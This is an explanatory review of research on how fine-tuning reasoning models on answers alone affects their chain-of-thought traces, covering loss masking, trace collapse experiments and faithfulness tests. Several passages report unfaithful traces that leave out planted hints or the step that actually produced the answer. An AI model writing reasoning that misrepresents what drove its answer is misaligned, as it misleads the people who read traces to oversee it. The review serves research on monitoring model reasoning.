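# Unsupervised reasoning traces: what happens to a model's written reasoning when fine-tuning scores only the final answer

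## What a training loss covers and what it leaves out

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text. Each step of this next-token training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

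Many recent models are reasoning models, which write intermediate steps between the question and the final answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain-of-thought. Writing it often improves the answer. Because a trace is usually in ordinary language, people also read it to find out why a model went wrong or whether to trust the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought with the help of GPT-4o. They estimated that 21.7% make a central claim that depends on the trace being an account of the model's internal computation. They think most of this confidence in traces is premature.

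After general training, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples that pair a question with a good response. Very often the examples contain an answer but no reasoning, or the developer has the reasoning but wants to score only the answer. In both cases, the training objective doesn't specify what the trace should be. What happens to the trace can only be learned by testing, and it depends on details of how the training text is laid out.

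The model writes nothing during supervised fine-tuning. The training program feeds it the whole example, question and response together, and the model predicts each token from the tokens that precede it in the example. If the example contains "13" where the model would have written "16", the next prediction is still based on the text with "13" in it. This is called teacher forcing. It makes training efficient, since one pass through the network yields a prediction at every position. It also means that the model trains on continuing text it was given, while in use it has to continue from its own.

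### The masked loss

Training works by lowering a number, the loss, which is large when the model gives the right tokens low probability. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EKLAV*, write it in a form that covers all the supervised cases. With a mask written out explicitly, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for that token. The $m_t$ form the loss mask, a list of zeros and ones. A token with a one is a target, and a token with a zero adds nothing to the sum. Ones on the whole response give the usual full loss. Ones on the final answer's tokens and nowhere else give the answer-only loss. The question's tokens normally get zeros in both.

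The gradient tells the training program which way to move. It is simplest at the logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each vocabulary item before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the derivative for a single token, and the mask carries straight through it:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{t,v}} = \frac{m_t}{\sum_s m_s}\left(p_{t,v} - \mathbb{1}[v = y_t]\right)$$

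Here $z_{t,v}$ is the logit of vocabulary item $v$ at position $t$, and the last term is one for the target token and zero for every other. So the gradient for the target's logit is the target's probability minus one, multiplied by the weight in front. Training raises that logit by an amount that shrinks as the target's probability approaches one.

Take a response with four trace tokens, to which the model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and one answer token at 0.8.

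| Token | Probability | $-\ln p$ | Gradient on its logit, full loss | Gradient on its logit, answer-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Trace 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Trace 3 | 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Trace 4 | 0.25 | 1.386 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Answer | 0.80 | 0.223 | −0.04 | −0.20 |

The full loss is the average of the five values in the third column, 0.876. The answer-only loss is 0.223. The answer supplies about 5% of the full loss with a four-token trace, and would supply about 0.02% with a 1,000-token trace of the same average difficulty. The developer might well care only about raising the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.99, but that would lower the full loss by just 0.043 with the four-token trace and 0.0002 with the 1,000-token trace.

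Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, start from exactly this imbalance and propose a second round of training on the answer alone. (They add the terms up instead of averaging them. That changes the size of the step but not the answer's share of it.)

Token counts overstate the effect somewhat, though. If the model gives the target token probability $p$, the squared length of the logit gradient is $(1-p)^2$ plus the squares of all the other tokens' probabilities. This approaches zero as $p$ approaches one, so a token the model already expects hardly changes the weights. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) concludes that poorly predicted tokens dominate the training signal. These tokens need not be the important ones. For example, when a smaller model trains on a stronger model's traces, it gives low probabilities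 to the stronger model's habitual self-talk, which therefore produces large gradients even though it carries little of the reasoning.

*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) gives a more favorable account of surprising tokens. In traces from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, the most frequent high-loss tokens were those marking a logical turn, and their average loss after training was similar in the two sets (1.533 and 1.784). The DeepSeek-R1 traces had a lower loss overall mainly because they contained more routine tokens, such as the parts of a simple sum. *Skip-Thinking* (2025) argues that these routine tokens weaken the gradient from the few tokens that carry the core logic. Averaging over more tokens does shrink that gradient, but tokens the model already predicts confidently add little gradient of their own. A long trace does reliably outweigh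 a short answer that the model already partly knows.

### Why a masked token still matters

A zero in the mask removes a token as a target but leaves it in the computation. Shi and colleagues describe the reasoning tokens in their second round as excluded from gradient computation, but that is true only of the tokens' role as targets.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position draw information from the hidden states of earlier positions. Each layer applies the same weights at every position, whether the token belongs to the question, the trace or the answer.

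Now follow the answer-only loss backwards. The model predicts the answer token from the hidden state just before it. That state has attended to the trace's hidden states in the layers below, so a small change in one of them would change the answer's probability. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to the trace's hidden states, and the training program passes it on to the weights that computed them. For the weights $\theta^{(\ell)}$ of layer $\ell$, with $h_s^{(\ell)}$ the hidden state at position $s$,

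$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta^{(\ell)}} = \sum_s \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_s^{(\ell)}}\,\frac{\partial h_s^{(\ell)}}{\partial \theta^{(\ell)}}$$

where the second factor holds the layer's inputs fixed. The sum runs over every position up to the answer, and the masked trace positions are in it. Singh and colleagues, whose experiment trains models to rank search results, spell out the same point.

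The logits at masked positions don't affect the loss, as the zeros in the table show. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a standard fine-tuning tool, therefore skips computing logits for these tokens by default, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. The masked positions still influence training through the layers below the logits.

Those layers also write the traces, so when the fine-tuned model gets a new question, the weights changed by the answer loss produce its reasoning too. The update made the right answer more probable after the given text. Any change to how the model writes traces was a side effect, and no term in the loss corrects that change if it is bad.

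The trace tokens in the training text are fixed, so the gradient cannot replace a wrong number with a right one or reward the model for having chosen a better step. A gradient through the trace also does not prove that the model will rely on its own trace after training, as Singh and colleagues note.

### How the trace enters training

The experiments differ mainly in where the trace comes from and which of its tokens, if any, are targets.

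| Set-up | Trace during training | What the training scores | How training can change the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | None, or an empty block | The answer, plus the empty block unless masked | Through the shared weights |
| Own trace, masked | Text the same model wrote earlier | The answer | Through the shared weights, including their work at trace positions |
| Teacher trace, masked | Text another model wrote | The answer | As for an own trace |
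| Sampled and rewarded | Text the model writes during training | The answer, through a reward | Sampled tokens become more or less probable with the reward |
| Fully supervised | Text from a person or another model | Trace and answer | Token by token towards the given text |

The first and last rows are ordinary practice. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two variants of one model, fine-tuned from the same mix of data. The developers removed any reasoning from the data for the variant that answers directly. For the variant that thinks first, they removed every conversation that lacked a reasoning trace and included both the trace and the final answer in the loss. *MathShikkha* (2026) tests the same contrast in a controlled experiment on mathematics problems in Bangla. It uses identical problems in both conditions, with only the answer as the target in one and worked reasoning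 plus the answer in the other. Both conditions mask the prompt, so that a difference in masking cannot be mistaken for a difference in supervision.

Reasoning models use a chat template, a fixed layout of markers with a slot for the reasoning. Training data without traces can omit the slot or include it empty, and *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) compares the two. If the loss includes the empty slot, its markers are targets like any others, and the model learns to open its reasoning and close it immediately. The trace is then fully supervised even though it is empty. The remedy in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* is to mask the empty slot, excluding it from the loss, either by itself or together with the prompt. A developer may not know the slot is there, since some templates insert it automatically. Singh and colleagues encountered this problem and had trouble masking the slot because the closing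 marker can split into different tokens depending on the characters next to it.

When the model wrote the trace itself, the text before the answer resembles what the model will write in use. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had a model reason about whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, kept the traces that led to the right decision, and computed the loss on the decision token alone. This method may provide only a weak training signal. If a trace has led the model to the right answer, the probability of that answer is probably already close to one, so the gradient formula gives a small gradient.

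A teacher trace contains material the student would not have produced, but it is available only during training. Afterward, the student has to answer after writing its own reasoning. The teacher trace also often states the answer, so the student can lower its loss by copying that answer, which doesn't help once the trace is gone.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a given response. The model writes a trace and an answer, and a program checks the answer. The update then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the attempts that scored well and lowers it in the others. This trains the trace's tokens directly, but only according to the answer's score, so a muddled trace that happens to reach the right answer is reinforced as much as a good one. A related family of methods replaces the check with the probability of the right answer given the trace. These methods aim to raise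 the marginal likelihood, which is the answer's probability summed over all the traces the model might write.

### What one can ask of a trace

Discussions of whether a trace is "good" often conflate several questions. An example from Barez and colleagues shows that these questions are separate. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It calculates the hypotenuse as 16, but then adds a hypotenuse of 13 to the two legs and answers 30, which is correct.

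The trace in the example appears to be well formed, meaning that it is present, non-empty and properly closed. Training can make a model fail even this basic requirement. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with only general training, and measured how reliably it produced the required reasoning and answer markers on grade-school mathematics. It scored 0.59 when the loss covered only the answers and 0.998 with the full loss, although the training text contained the markers both times.

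The reasoning is also legible to anyone who remembers school geometry. Legibility depends as much on the reader as on the model, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes how important a step seems from how important it is to the answer.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of its domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. A trace that gives the hypotenuse, the square root of 169, as 16 and then as 13 is not a valid derivation, because 16 is wrong and contradicts the 13 that follows.

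Consistency is a narrower property. A trace is consistent if its conclusion matches the model's answer, for example if both are 30, even when the steps in the middle are nonsense. A flawless derivation is not consistent if the model then gives a different answer.

Causal use is the degree to which changing the trace's content changes the answer. Measuring it requires editing the trace, because reading alone can't show whether the answer depends on it. If 16 is changed to 20 and the model still answers 30, that line didn't affect the answer. If changing the 13 in the last line to 14 moves the answer to 31, the model was using that line. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the question to the answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. A model can use both at once, so causal use is a matter of degree.

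Faithfulness, the most demanding of these properties, is how accurately the trace reports what produced the answer. The triangle trace is unfaithful because the network computed or recalled 13 somewhere, but the trace doesn't show the correction. Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements. The steps must be causally relevant, meaning that changing them would change the conclusion. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning and not on some unstated factor. The account must be complete, including every critical cause, and it must be sound by the standards of correct reasoning.

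The fourth requirement fits poorly with the other three. Barez and colleagues concede that a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, yet they call all four requirements jointly necessary. *Measuring AI Reasoning* does not include validity in faithfulness, which seems the better choice because someone debugging a model wants an accurate record of its mistakes.

The main disagreement is over how complete a trace must be. A common experiment plants a hint at the answer in the question and checks whether the trace mentions it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Measuring AI Reasoning* relays critics' objection that such tests confuse a cause's involvement with its mention, since an unmentioned hint may still act through the steps of the trace. The objection is fair as a point about causal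 use, but readers still can't learn of an unmentioned hint from the trace. Barez and colleagues want a trace to list the causes that mattered rather than every internal computation, but it is rarely obvious from outside which causes those were.

### The truncation and filler tests

Most measurements of causal use go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's example, a model is asked what 5! equals. It writes that 5! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that the product is 120, and that the answer is therefore 120.

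The truncation test cuts the trace short and asks for the answer immediately. With only the first line left, the model in the illustration answers 50, so the missing lines affected its answer. In the experiment, Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 traces per question from a model with 175 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each trace after every sentence and recorded how often the answer matched the one given after the full trace. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. This sensitivity had little to do with how much the reasoning helped; one set of logic questions ranked second in sensitivity, although reasoning raised accuracy on it by only about one point.

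A companion test inserts a mistake into the trace and lets the model continue from there. In one problem, the correct answer was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%, but the altered trace used 20% instead of 24%. The model followed the altered trace and got 6%, which was not among the options, then answered 4.67%.

The filler test replaces the trace with rows of dots, which have no content. It tests a different possible explanation, that a trace helps only because extra tokens let the network do more computation, whatever the tokens are. Lanham and colleagues found that the dots did not improve accuracy, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks. However, several newer models do answer mathematics questions better when filler comes before the answer.

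Both outcomes of the truncation test are ambiguous. If the answer stays the same after the trace is cut short, the trace may have played no part in it, or the model may have used the trace to check an initial guess and found nothing wrong this time. If the answer changes, the cause may be the disrupted format rather than the missing reasoning. Mendi and Bent demonstrate this with a model that decides to speak up at nearly every opportunity when its written reasoning is switched off (no-think mode). Cutting its trace short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing reasoning with filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the apparent dependence on the reasoning came from breaking the format, which pushed the model towards its no-think behaviour whatever the trace had contained.

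So they compared the truncated trace with the filler as well as with the full trace. Given the first half of the real reasoning, the model made decisions closer to those it made after the full trace than it did with the filler. The effect was modest but statistically reliable, and it is a better estimate of what the reasoning's content contributes than the raw count of changed answers.

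## Reasoning models trained on answers that come without reasoning

Most of the data a company could use to specialize a reasoning model contains no reasoning. *Preserving the trace* (Li and Debnath, 2026) gives the example of a support ticket, where the record shows which category an agent filed it under but not why. Fine-tuning on such records is the simplest case to study because there is no trace to score or mask.

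Earlier work had found that fine-tuning can make a model's reasoning traces less faithful. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang tested whether four reasoning models still write traces at all when fine-tuned on answers that come without reasoning. They use "reasoning-trace collapse" to mean the progressive loss of well-formed traces during fine-tuning.

### The models, the data and the measures

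All four models are free to download and have seven or eight billion weights. Qwen3-8B writes both the opening and closing markers of its reasoning block. For Olmo-3-7B, the chat template supplies the opening marker, so the model's output starts inside the reasoning block. Llama-R1-8B is a Llama model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and Nemotron-7B is Nvidia's version of Qwen2.5-7B, also trained on written reasoning.

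The training set was 2,674 chemistry questions from SciKnowEval, a science benchmark. The responses came from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which added explanations to the answers. Each response gives an explanation and then the answer, with no reasoning markers around the explanation. So the data contains some reasoning, but in the part of the response where a reasoning model puts its final answer. A model that stops writing traces may still explain itself there, and the measures below would not detect it.

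Twist and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They made three passes over the data, about 2,000 steps of four examples each, and ran every condition with two random seeds. LoRA tends to preserve what a model could already do, so fine-tuning all the weights might do more damage.

They tested the model every 100 steps on 256 questions from each of three sets: chemistry questions held out from training, grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python programming tasks (EvalPlus). With so few questions, most mid-range percentages are uncertain by about seven points either way. The model always picked its most probable next token, and the prompt and response together could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

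A program checked whether each response had a well-formed trace and sorted the failures into three kinds. An empty trace has markers with nothing between them, a missing trace is one the program can't find, and a truncated trace begins but never properly closes. Twist and colleagues labeled 100 responses by hand, and their labels all matched the program's.

They also recorded accuracy twice, over all responses and over those with a well-formed trace only. The two are related by

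$$A = w\,a_w + e\,a_e + m\,a_m$$

where $A$ is overall accuracy, $w$, $e$ and $m$ are the shares of responses with well-formed, empty and missing traces, and each $a$ is the accuracy within that group. Truncated responses add nothing, because they have no separate final answer to mark. Before any fine-tuning, for example, Qwen3-8B wrote a well-formed trace for 73.0% of the chemistry questions and got 39.6% of those right. The product is 28.9%, which is exactly its overall accuracy. The other 27% of its traces were truncated, and every one of those questions counted as wrong.

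Twist and colleagues treat a falling $w$ with a steady $a_w$ as the signature of collapse. Such a model still does well when it reasons, but it reasons less often.

### An empty block or no block

Training text without reasoning traces can either include an empty reasoning block or omit the block. By default, Qwen3-8B's template includes an empty block, and the other three models' templates omit it. The first experiment tried both formats on all four models.

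Training on an empty block teaches a model not to reason. In an example from Li and Debnath, who trained a related Qwen model to label banking messages, the empty block made up three of the target's nine tokens. The chemistry explanations are longer, so the block is a smaller part of the loss, but it's the same few tokens in every example and so very easy to learn. Qwen3 also already writes exactly this block when a user switches its reasoning off, as the examples in ms-swift's training guide, *Qwen3 Best Practices*, show. Fine-tuning on empty blocks therefore trains Qwen3-8B to go into no-think mode without being asked.

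If there is no reasoning block, the first word the model has to predict in its turn is the first word of the explanation, so it learns to begin there.

The table gives the results at the last check, in percent, with each model's default format marked.

| Model | Training format | Chemistry: well-formed | Chemistry: accuracy | GSM8K: well-formed | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 73.0 | 28.9 | 98.4 | 95.3 |
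| | Empty block (default) | 0.0 | 54.1 | 60.2 | 79.5 |
| | No block | 0.0 | 52.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | Before training | 73.0 | 34.0 | 100.0 | 94.5 |
| | Empty block | 0.0 | 51.4 | 99.8 | 93.0 |
| | No block (default) | 0.0 | 53.5 | 99.4 | 92.4 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Before training | 57.4 | 32.4 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| | Empty block | 70.9 | 43.2 | 100.0 | 70.1 |
| | No block (default) | 0.2 | 54.5 | 58.6 | 69.9 |
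| Olmo-3-7B | Before training | 83.6 | 23.8 | 99.6 | 96.5 |
| | Empty block | 61.5 | 22.9 | 79.7 | 74.8 |
| | No block (default) | 59.2 | 19.9 | 44.9 | 41.4 |

On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing well-formed traces altogether in both formats. With empty blocks, Qwen3-8B's share of well-formed traces fell to about 10% by step 400, before completing one pass through the training set, and to zero by step 700. Meanwhile, its accuracy nearly doubled, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have considered the run successful and missed the loss of the traces.

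Llama-R1-8B kept 71% of its chemistry traces with an empty block and almost none without. The 71% is higher than the 57% it started with. It is unclear why an empty block protects this model and not Qwen3-8B. A model's default format does not reliably indicate which format is safer. Qwen3-8B did better on GSM8K without its default empty block, while Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B kept more of their reasoning with an empty block, which is not their default.

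None of these models trained on mathematics, so the GSM8K columns show how far the habit spread. Nemotron-7B had stopped reasoning on chemistry entirely but still reasoned about nearly every mathematics problem. Qwen3-8B with empty blocks dropped to 60% well-formed traces and 80% accuracy, but it was right 98% of the time when the trace was well formed. Twist and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could still reason as well as before but did so less often.

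That seems right, but nearly all of Qwen3-8B's loss in accuracy comes from the 18.2% of responses where it began a trace and never properly closed it, not from the 21.7% with an empty trace. By the formula, well-formed traces account for about 59 of the 79.5 points. The other 20 have to come from the responses with an empty trace, so the model got about 93% of those right. On problems this easy, Qwen3-8B could skip the trace with little loss of accuracy, though it may have written the steps in its answer instead.

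The model may have kept reasoning mainly about the easier problems, but this could have inflated the 98% only slightly, since the model had scored about 97% on almost the full set before training. Twist and colleagues also followed individual problems in one run. Of the 152 that had a well-formed trace and a right answer at the end, about 147 had both 400 steps earlier.

After training with empty blocks, Llama-R1-8B still wrote a well-formed trace for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. The reasoning did get worse in this case, and counting traces would not have detected it.

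Programming was the least affected. Most models still wrote well-formed traces for about 90% or more of the tasks, and the lowest figure was 69%, for Llama-R1-8B without a block.

### Taking the empty block out of the loss

In the second experiment, Twist and colleagues masked the empty block, as ms-swift already recommends for training on data without reasoning. One version keeps the question as a training target, and the other (response only) masks it too.

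With the block masked, the loss rewards neither closing it immediately nor filling it with reasoning. What the model writes after the opening marker therefore depends on its earlier training and on the side effects of the answer loss. The model also isn't trained to answer after real reasoning, as it would be if the masked trace had content.

Twist and colleagues compared this with teacher traces. They gave GPT-5-mini each question with its correct response and asked for a short summary of the reasoning steps. After two attempts they had usable traces for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples, and they kept the other 266 without traces. The teacher had already seen each answer, so its traces explain the answer but leave out the search for it.

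| Model | Training | Chemistry: well-formed | Chemistry: accuracy | GSM8K: well-formed | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Empty block masked | 81.4 | 42.8 | 99.8 | 96.5 |
| | Response only | 83.0 | 45.1 | 99.6 | 96.5 |
| | Teacher traces | 99.2 | 50.8 | 99.6 | 96.7 |
| Nemotron-7B | Empty block masked | 75.4 | 44.3 | 100.0 | 94.7 |
| | Response only | 82.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 92.6 |
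| | Teacher traces | 97.9 | 44.7 | 100.0 | 92.8 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Empty block masked | 61.7 | 41.8 | 100.0 | 71.7 |
| | Response only | 53.7 | 38.9 | 99.0 | 77.5 |
| | Teacher traces | 98.2 | 55.3 | 100.0 | 68.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Empty block masked | 61.9 | 20.7 | 69.3 | 64.8 |
| | Response only | 71.3 | 31.8 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| | Teacher traces | 23.6 | 10.9 | 21.9 | 21.1 |

For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, masking prevented new failures but left most of the existing ones. Both models had 73% well-formed traces on chemistry before training and 75% to 83% after it. Almost all of the remaining failures were truncations, which affected 16% to 25% of responses, compared with 27% before any fine-tuning. Llama-R1-8B showed the same pattern, except that its main failure was omitting the trace, which it did on 43% of chemistry questions before training and 37% to 45% after training with a mask.

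With masking, Qwen3-8B kept its reasoning traces but scored only 43% to 45% on chemistry, against 52% to 54% when it had stopped reasoning. The difference came from truncated traces. Among its well-formed traces, the masked model was right 53% to 54% of the time, about the same as the collapsed model over all questions. The questions on which it never finished are probably harder than average, so a larger token budget wouldn't recover the whole gap. A developer who wanted only chemistry answers from this model, with little compute, would have had no reason to prevent the collapse.

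Training on teacher traces produced well-formed traces most reliably in three of the four models, at rates of 98% to 99% on chemistry. Presumably the models learned to write short traces like the teacher's summaries, which are more likely to finish. The answers that followed these traces weren't more accurate, however. When its trace was well-formed, Nemotron-7B answered correctly 46% of the time after training on teacher traces and 59% to 61% of the time with masking. Some of that gap must arise because the teacher-trained model also finished its traces on the hard questions. Still, its overall chemistry accuracy was no better than with masking, even though it completed more traces.

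### Why Olmo-3-7B leaves its traces open

Olmo-3-7B didn't follow this pattern. Masking had no clear benefit on GSM8K, where the model kept 80% of its traces with an ordinary unmasked empty block and 69% and 53% with the two masks. Teacher traces were the least effective remedy for the form of its traces, though they were the most effective for the other models. Only 22% of its GSM8K traces were well formed, but when it finished a trace, it was right 96% of the time.

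Nearly all of its failures were truncations, which can happen because the model reaches the length limit or because it ends its response while the reasoning block is still open. Twist and colleagues distinguished these two causes in one of their training runs.

| Olmo-3-7B trained with | Chemistry: truncated | of which ran out of room | GSM8K: truncated | of which ran out of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
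| No block | 41.8 | 39.8 | 55.1 | 0.4 |
| Empty block | 39.1 | 37.1 | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Teacher traces | 77.7 | 12.1 | 78.9 | 0.0 |

On chemistry, Olmo-3-7B mostly reasoned until it hit the limit, unless it had trained on teacher traces. A higher limit might have let some of the cut-off traces finish. On GSM8K, the model stopped before reaching the limit, so raising it would make no difference.

Olmo-3-7B's template at least explains why these failures count as truncated. The template, printed in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), ends the prompt with the opening marker of the reasoning block, so the model can't leave the block out. If it writes an explanation and an answer and then stops, as training without a block taught it to do, the program finds a block that never closes and records a truncated trace. When Llama-R1-8B skips its block, the program records a missing trace and still grades the answer.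 Some of Olmo-3-7B's "truncated" responses on GSM8K could therefore be complete solutions written inside the unclosed block, in which case its 41% accuracy understates what it can do. Twist and colleagues are careful not to claim that the unfinished reasoning is wrong.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the teacher traces had closing markers and training on them made early stopping more common. Twist and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning in Olmo-3-7B's original training may interact badly with later supervised fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

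A mismatch in style between teacher and student could also explain the problem with Olmo-3-7B. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming solutions written entirely by gpt-oss-120b, a much stronger model. Qwen3-8B's score on OJBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 18.8% to 8.7%. They then had the two models take turns, with the teacher writing the technical content and the student writing connecting phrases such as "wait" and "but". Training on these mixed traces raised the score to 25.4%. Teacher traces can therefore hurt a model that already has its own way of reasoning. But training Qwen3-8B on GPT-5-mini's summaries caused no trouble, so the problem with Olmo-3-7B depends on the particular student and teacher.

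Shenfeld and colleagues had the same difficulty with this model on different data. They fine-tuned it on medical questions whose responses contained no reasoning traces. Accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and the average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. They interpret the shorter responses as a collapse in reasoning depth, though traces that stopped early would also lower the average.

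Their remedy uses the model as its own teacher. One copy receives the question and the example response. The other receives only the question and writes a response. Training then moves the second copy's token probabilities towards the first's at every position in that response. The trace therefore receives a training signal even though the data contains no traces, and the signal comes from a model with the same reasoning style. Accuracy rose to 43.7% with an average of 4,180 tokens. The method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

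### How far the result extends

Twist and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment under other conditions, with one seed each. They tried half and double the original learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Models generally kept their traces longer at the lower rate but learned less chemistry, and the higher rate had the opposite effect. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B lost their chemistry traces quickly at every rate.

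A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also lost its chemistry traces with either format. Both kinds of masking preserved them, as did teacher traces. When Twist and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with empty blocks on mathematics, its traces disappeared on GSM8K and chemistry but mostly survived on programming. Training on code reduced traces most on programming. The collapse is often strongest in the domain the model was trained on, which is where the developer intends to use it.

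The experiments used only two seeds, but for Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, the models compared closely, the final share of well-formed traces never differed by more than 6.6 points between seeds. With a fresh sample of GSM8K problems, Qwen3-8B dropped 34 points instead of the original 38.

*GRADE* (2026), a project that trains models to evaluate AI tutors, independently reports another case. After LoRA fine-tuning, a model with reasoning on left the trace empty and then wrote out solutions to the mathematics problems, although its task was to produce labels. It scored 0.22 on one of the labels, compared with 0.72 with reasoning off.

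The finding that masking is enough did not hold for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a smaller relative of Qwen3-8B. When Li and Debnath fine-tuned it on 900 GSM8K answers, its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 34.5% and it stopped writing traces. With the empty block masked, accuracy was 32.8% and the model still wrote no traces. Combining the mask with a penalty for drifting from the model's original token probabilities brought accuracy back to 96.0% and the rate of well-formed traces to 99%.

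Differences in training probably explain much of the apparent conflict between the two results. Li and Debnath used a learning rate ten times higher than Twist and colleagues did, and they trained on bare answers. Both differences should put more pressure on the shared weights to produce an answer immediately. The penalty directly counteracts that pressure, whereas masking does not. Masking was probably sufficient for Twist and colleagues because their training created less of this pressure.

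Masking also works only if the template inserts a reasoning block. The template of Gemma-4-31B, another model Li and Debnath studied, doesn't insert one when the reasoning is absent, so the mask covered nothing and only the penalty remained. The model then reasoned on just 30% of GSM8K problems. Li and Debnath recommend printing one training example exactly as the template formats it before starting training.

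### What the surviving traces contain

All of these percentages are about form, and a well-formed trace need not make sense.

Twist and colleagues checked the quality of the traces once, using 100 well-formed GSM8K traces from Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning and 100 from after it. GPT-5-mini judged each step without seeing the final answer, and rated 94% of the earlier traces and 92% of the later ones correct. So for this model and task, the traces that remained well-formed after fine-tuning were still mostly valid derivations. The check didn't include the chemistry traces that masking preserved, where the remedy matters most.

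Li and Debnath found that such traces can be worthless. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on banking messages with the empty block masked, and 99.4% of its traces were well formed. But in 99.7% of cases the trace contained only the answer, which the model repeated after closing the block. One might expect this from masking. The loss no longer rewarded the model for closing the block immediately but still rewarded it for producing a label immediately, and the model began producing the label one step early, inside the block.

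They suspect that the traces masking preserved in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* may also be little more than copied answers. That may be true of some, but it can't be true of all, because 16% to 18% of Qwen3-8B's chemistry traces were truncated even with masking, and a model that only copies its answer into the reasoning block can easily close the block. The chemistry responses also contain explanations, so even a copied response would contain more than a label. Someone would have to read the traces to find out which ones are copies.

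Even a trace with real reasoning in it may have no effect on the answer. In an earlier round of experiments, Li and Debnath checked this with Lanham and colleagues' inserted-mistake test. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before any fine-tuning, followed the error 45% of the time on competition mathematics and 1% of the time on banking messages. After fine-tuning with the mask and the penalty, the figures were 48% and 0.3%. Fine-tuning had preserved the traces on both tasks, and on the banking messages the answers hardly depended on them, just as before. The models trained on teacher traces followed the error 16% of the time on banking messages, which makes their traces the more informative ones to read on that task. (Li and Debnath work for Crusoe, which sells the cloud service they used to generate the teacher traces.)

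## Fine-tuning with reasoning switched off, then switching it back on

Missing traces are easy to notice because a program can count them. But many models still write full traces after fine-tuning on direct answers, especially when the prompt asks for steps. To find out whether those traces have changed, someone has to read them or test their effect on the answer.

*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes models that were fine-tuned without reasoning and then tested with it. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights. None of them has a separate block for reasoning, but they write numbered steps when the prompt tells them to think step by step, so the training could leave reasoning out and the test could ask for it.

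### Reasoning that got worse and mattered less

Lobo and colleagues trained on MedQA (questions from US medical licensing exams), CosmosQA (common-sense questions about short passages) and GSM8K, and used a second medical set, MedMCQA, for testing. The MedQA and CosmosQA examples had answers but no reasoning steps. On GSM8K, training on answers alone didn't improve accuracy, so they used the written solutions that come with the dataset.

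All three models did worse on GSM8K after fine-tuning than before when they wrote out their steps. Accuracy with reasoning fell in many other cases too, and Llama lost the most. Fine-tuning generally improved the GPT models' accuracy when they answered directly, so their losses were mostly in the reasoning. Llama's losses were broader, since training on MedQA or CosmosQA also hurt its direct answers to math problems.

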